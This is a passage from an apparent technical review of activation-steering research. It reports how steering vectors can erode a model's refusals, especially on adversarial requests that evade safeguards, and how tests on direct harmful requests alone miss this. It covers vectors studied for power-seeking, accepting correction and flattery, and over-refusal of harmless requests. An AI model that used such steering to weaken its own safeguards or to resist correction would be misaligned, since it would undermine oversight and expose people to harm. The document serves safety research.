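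Without the filter, steering worked better on refusals and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Protecting ordinary instructions therefore seems to protect other behaviours as well, though only incidentally. Because the filter limits an average, it can miss severe damage to a few instructions. A vector would also pass if it altered only the model's answers to moral dilemmas.

A different safeguard steers only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target prompts. For removing refusals, this worked as well as steering without the filter, and entanglement stayed near the level seen with the filter. It did poorly for bias because prompts about bias resembled ordinary instructions, so the method often steered when it shouldn't have. Even with this safeguard, steering Llama to avoid contradicting supplied texts made it more biased, less moral and less likely to refuse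 harmful requests.

### Related behaviours and unfamiliar conditions

A broad benchmark can still miss damage that appears only under unusual conditions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, test fewer behaviours but choose them for their relation to the target. They ask whether steering is specific in three ways:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities.
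- Control specificity means that it keeps a named behaviour closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour when the inputs differ from those used to build the vector.

They mainly studied over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted the model to answer more of these requests while still refusing harmful ones. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with three of the five methods. Results for the unsteered model are percentages, and the others are changes from those in percentage points. The last column covers harmful requests written to get around the model's safeguards.

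| Method | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | 55 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference of averages | +8 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear classifier | +10 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Target direction made perpendicular to refusal | +9 | −1 | −3 | −25 |

Safety under adversarial conditions fell by 5 to 30 points for every combination of five methods and four models. On direct harmful requests, most changes were not statistically significant, so someone who tested only direct requests would usually have approved the steered model.

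These vectors came from a version of the experiment in which the researchers explicitly tried to preserve refusals of harmful requests. They had added examples of these refusals to the training data, or made the steering direction perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusals. So naming a behaviour and giving it weight did not protect it on inputs unlike the examples. Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from Qwen2.5-7B along their two main directions of variation and found that adversarial requests lay much closer to harmless requests than direct harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests could easily do the same for adversarial ones. The plot suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it, because two directions show only part of an activation.

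The problem extends beyond refusals. The researchers also steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned. These models still answered well from memory when there was no document, but irrelevant documents misled them more often.

Goyal and Daumé are unusually explicit about the behaviour to keep, but their procedure still contains a default weight. They choose α to maximise the share of over-refused requests that the model answers minus the share of harmful requests that it answers. The two shares count equally, so a setting that raised them by 20 and 10 percentage points would beat one that raised them by 9 and 0, even though many developers would choose the second.

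### Similarity to the refusal direction

Predicting damage from the vector itself would take much less work. A developer could compute its cosine similarity to the refusal direction and reject any vector that points the opposite way. Li, Fastowski and colleagues give the best evidence for this. They built vectors for nine behaviours in each of six models and measured how quickly unsafe compliance changed as they increased α. In one adversarial setting, the cosine explained between 85% and 91% of the variation among vectors in five of the models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. When they gave the models harmful requests directly, it explained between 61% and 92% in all six.

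Ong and colleagues tested a longer list of behaviours and, in contrast, found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusals. They warn that low similarity is no evidence of safety. Plain cosine was the best similarity measure on Qwen2.5-7B, but on the Gemma models, rescaling the activations first so that all directions had equal variance worked better. To learn which measure suits a model, a developer has to measure the side effects that the similarity was supposed to predict.

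Both results may be correct, because the studies used different behaviours and different tests of refusal. Nine vectors per model is also a small sample. The cosine seems useful for deciding which vectors to test first, but a developer cannot tell beforehand whether it will work for a new vector.

Even where a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts refusals well, it doesn't measure whether the vector is desirable. One of the nine vectors steered models towards opposing LGBTQ rights. It pointed the same way as the refusal direction and reduced unsafe compliance, so a developer who ranked vectors by cosine would have placed it among the safest. In the Qwen models, it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

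If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, removing the overlap should repair the vector. With r as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v − (v·r)r

Li and colleagues found that this reduced the average disturbance in unsafe compliance by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Such a small reduction is compatible with the strong correlations if refusal depends on several directions. Suppose a model has two, and researchers know only the first. One steering vector pushes against the first direction by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, while another pushes against them by 0.2 and 0.8. If the damage is the sum of the two pushes, the push against the known direction predicts it perfectly, but removing that push eliminates only a fifth of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that later layers may recreate the removed component.

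### Learning which part to remove

Li and Kasneci therefore don't assume that they know the harmful direction. They learn a direction r for each steering vector, subtract the vector's component along it, and rescale the result to the original length. Three measurements guide the choice:

- The safety loss measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal words on harmful requests, compared with the unsteered model.
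- The effect loss measures how far the repaired vector's outputs depart from the original vector's, on prompts that call for the steered behaviour.
- The false-refusal loss measures how much steering raises the probability of refusal words on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The method minimises the safety loss while keeping the other two below stated tolerances:

minimise L_safety subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_false ≤ ε_f

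They tested vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The table shows unsafe compliance, in percent, averaged over these behaviours and seven test conditions.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
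| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The intended effect mostly remained, averaging 105% of its original size on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. At the main steering strength tested, the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous was at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered model's.

The repair also worked in three test conditions of kinds that the method had not seen during training. Goyal and Daumé's explicit protection had failed under a similar change of conditions. Li and Kasneci trained on harmful requests phrased in several ways, which may explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many respects to be sure.

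### Tolerances and multipliers as weights

The method enforces the tolerances by minimising

L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f)

The multipliers λ_e and λ_f act as protection weights, but the developer sets only their starting values. After each training step, the method updates them by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(L − ε))

where η is a step size. With the settings for Qwen2.5-7B, λ_e starts at 0.4, η is 0.25 and ε_e is 0.003. If the effect loss is 0.043, it exceeds the tolerance by 0.04, so λ_e rises to 0.41 and the next step gives the effect slightly more protection. If the loss is below the tolerance, λ_e falls, leaving more freedom to improve safety.

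The developer sets a tolerance for damage, and the method finds the weight needed to stay within it. The same tolerance may need a large weight in a model where refusal and the steered behaviour are strongly entangled, and almost none where they are separate. At a solution, the multiplier also gives the rate at which raising the tolerance lowers the safety loss. If λ_e settles at 0.4, raising the tolerance by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.004. Changing the tolerance changes the vector, unlike in least-change erasure, where the weights cancel.

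Li and Kasneci show this by varying ε_e for the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, the effect is the change in the behaviour's score, which a language model rates on a scale from 0 to 10. Unsafe compliance is given as the change in percentage points relative to no steering.

| Vector | Unsafe compliance | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +9.85 | +1.64 |
| Repaired, tolerance 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 |
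| Repaired, tolerance 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 |
| Repaired, tolerance 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 |

Increasing the tolerance tenfold improves safety by another 1.26 points but removes more than half of the remaining effect.

Removing a constraint shows what it was protecting. For the vector that makes Llama more willing to accept correction, the full method left unsafe compliance 1.57 points above the unsteered level. Without the limit on false refusals, unsafe compliance was only 0.21 points above that level, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 13 points. Without either constraint, unsafe compliance was 0.70 points below the unsteered level, the best result, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points, which made the model nearly useless.

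The published tolerances, however, reflect tuning as well as judgements about what to protect. Li and Kasneci allow no increase in false refusals, which is a clear priority, but they chose ε_e by trial as the smallest value that brought safety close to its original level. This was 0.005 for Llama and 0.003 for the Qwen models. They also tuned the starting multipliers for each model. The problem can have several local solutions, so the method doesn't guarantee the best vector or exact compliance with the limits.

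### How far the repair can be trusted

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable part of the steering vector. The results show something slightly different, that a nearby vector can have the intended effect with much less harm. On both Qwen models, the repaired vector left the model safer than it had been without steering. The safety loss rewards this because it keeps falling as the likelihood of refusal rises above its original level.

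Subtracting a direction can also give a vector an effect it didn't have before. For example, if the first axis stands for the intended behaviour and the second for refusal, the vector v = (1, 0) doesn't push towards refusal. Removing its component along (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.64, 0.48), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) after rescaling, and this repaired vector does push towards refusal. This can't fully explain why the repaired vectors reduced unsafe compliance on the Qwen models, because they did so whether the developer added or subtracted them, and subtracting a vector that pushes towards refusal should weaken refusals.

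The learned directions were similar across behaviours but not identical, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. When the researchers averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a fourth vector, for flattery, the rise in unsafe compliance fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned specifically for the flattery vector lowered unsafe compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Developers therefore can't expect a correction learned for one vector to work fully on another.

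Training uses a crude proxy for refusal, based on the first four tokens of an answer and a short list of common refusal tokens (17 for Qwen and 10 for Llama), including "cannot" and "not". An answer that begins with an apology and then gives harmful advice would count as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words might be missed. In the final tests, a separate language model judged the complete answers, so the reported improvement doesn't depend on the proxy alone. The models are fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the main experiments used the three behaviours that were easiest to steer.

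Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. Averaged across the three behaviours, unsafe compliance after repair was never more than 4.6 points above the unsteered level in any test condition. With the repaired vector for accepting correction on Llama, at the highest strength, unsafe compliance was 12.5 points above the unsteered level in one condition, though the original vector had raised it by 47.2 points.

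The constraints protect only what the three measurements cover. Steering Llama towards accepting correction lowered its score on school mathematics by 6.8 points, from 81.9%, and the repaired vector lowered it by 6.7. To recover the mathematics, a developer would need to add a constraint for it, with its own prompts and tolerance. The effect loss also treats everything the original vector did on the chosen prompts as intended, including any unwanted change in those answers.
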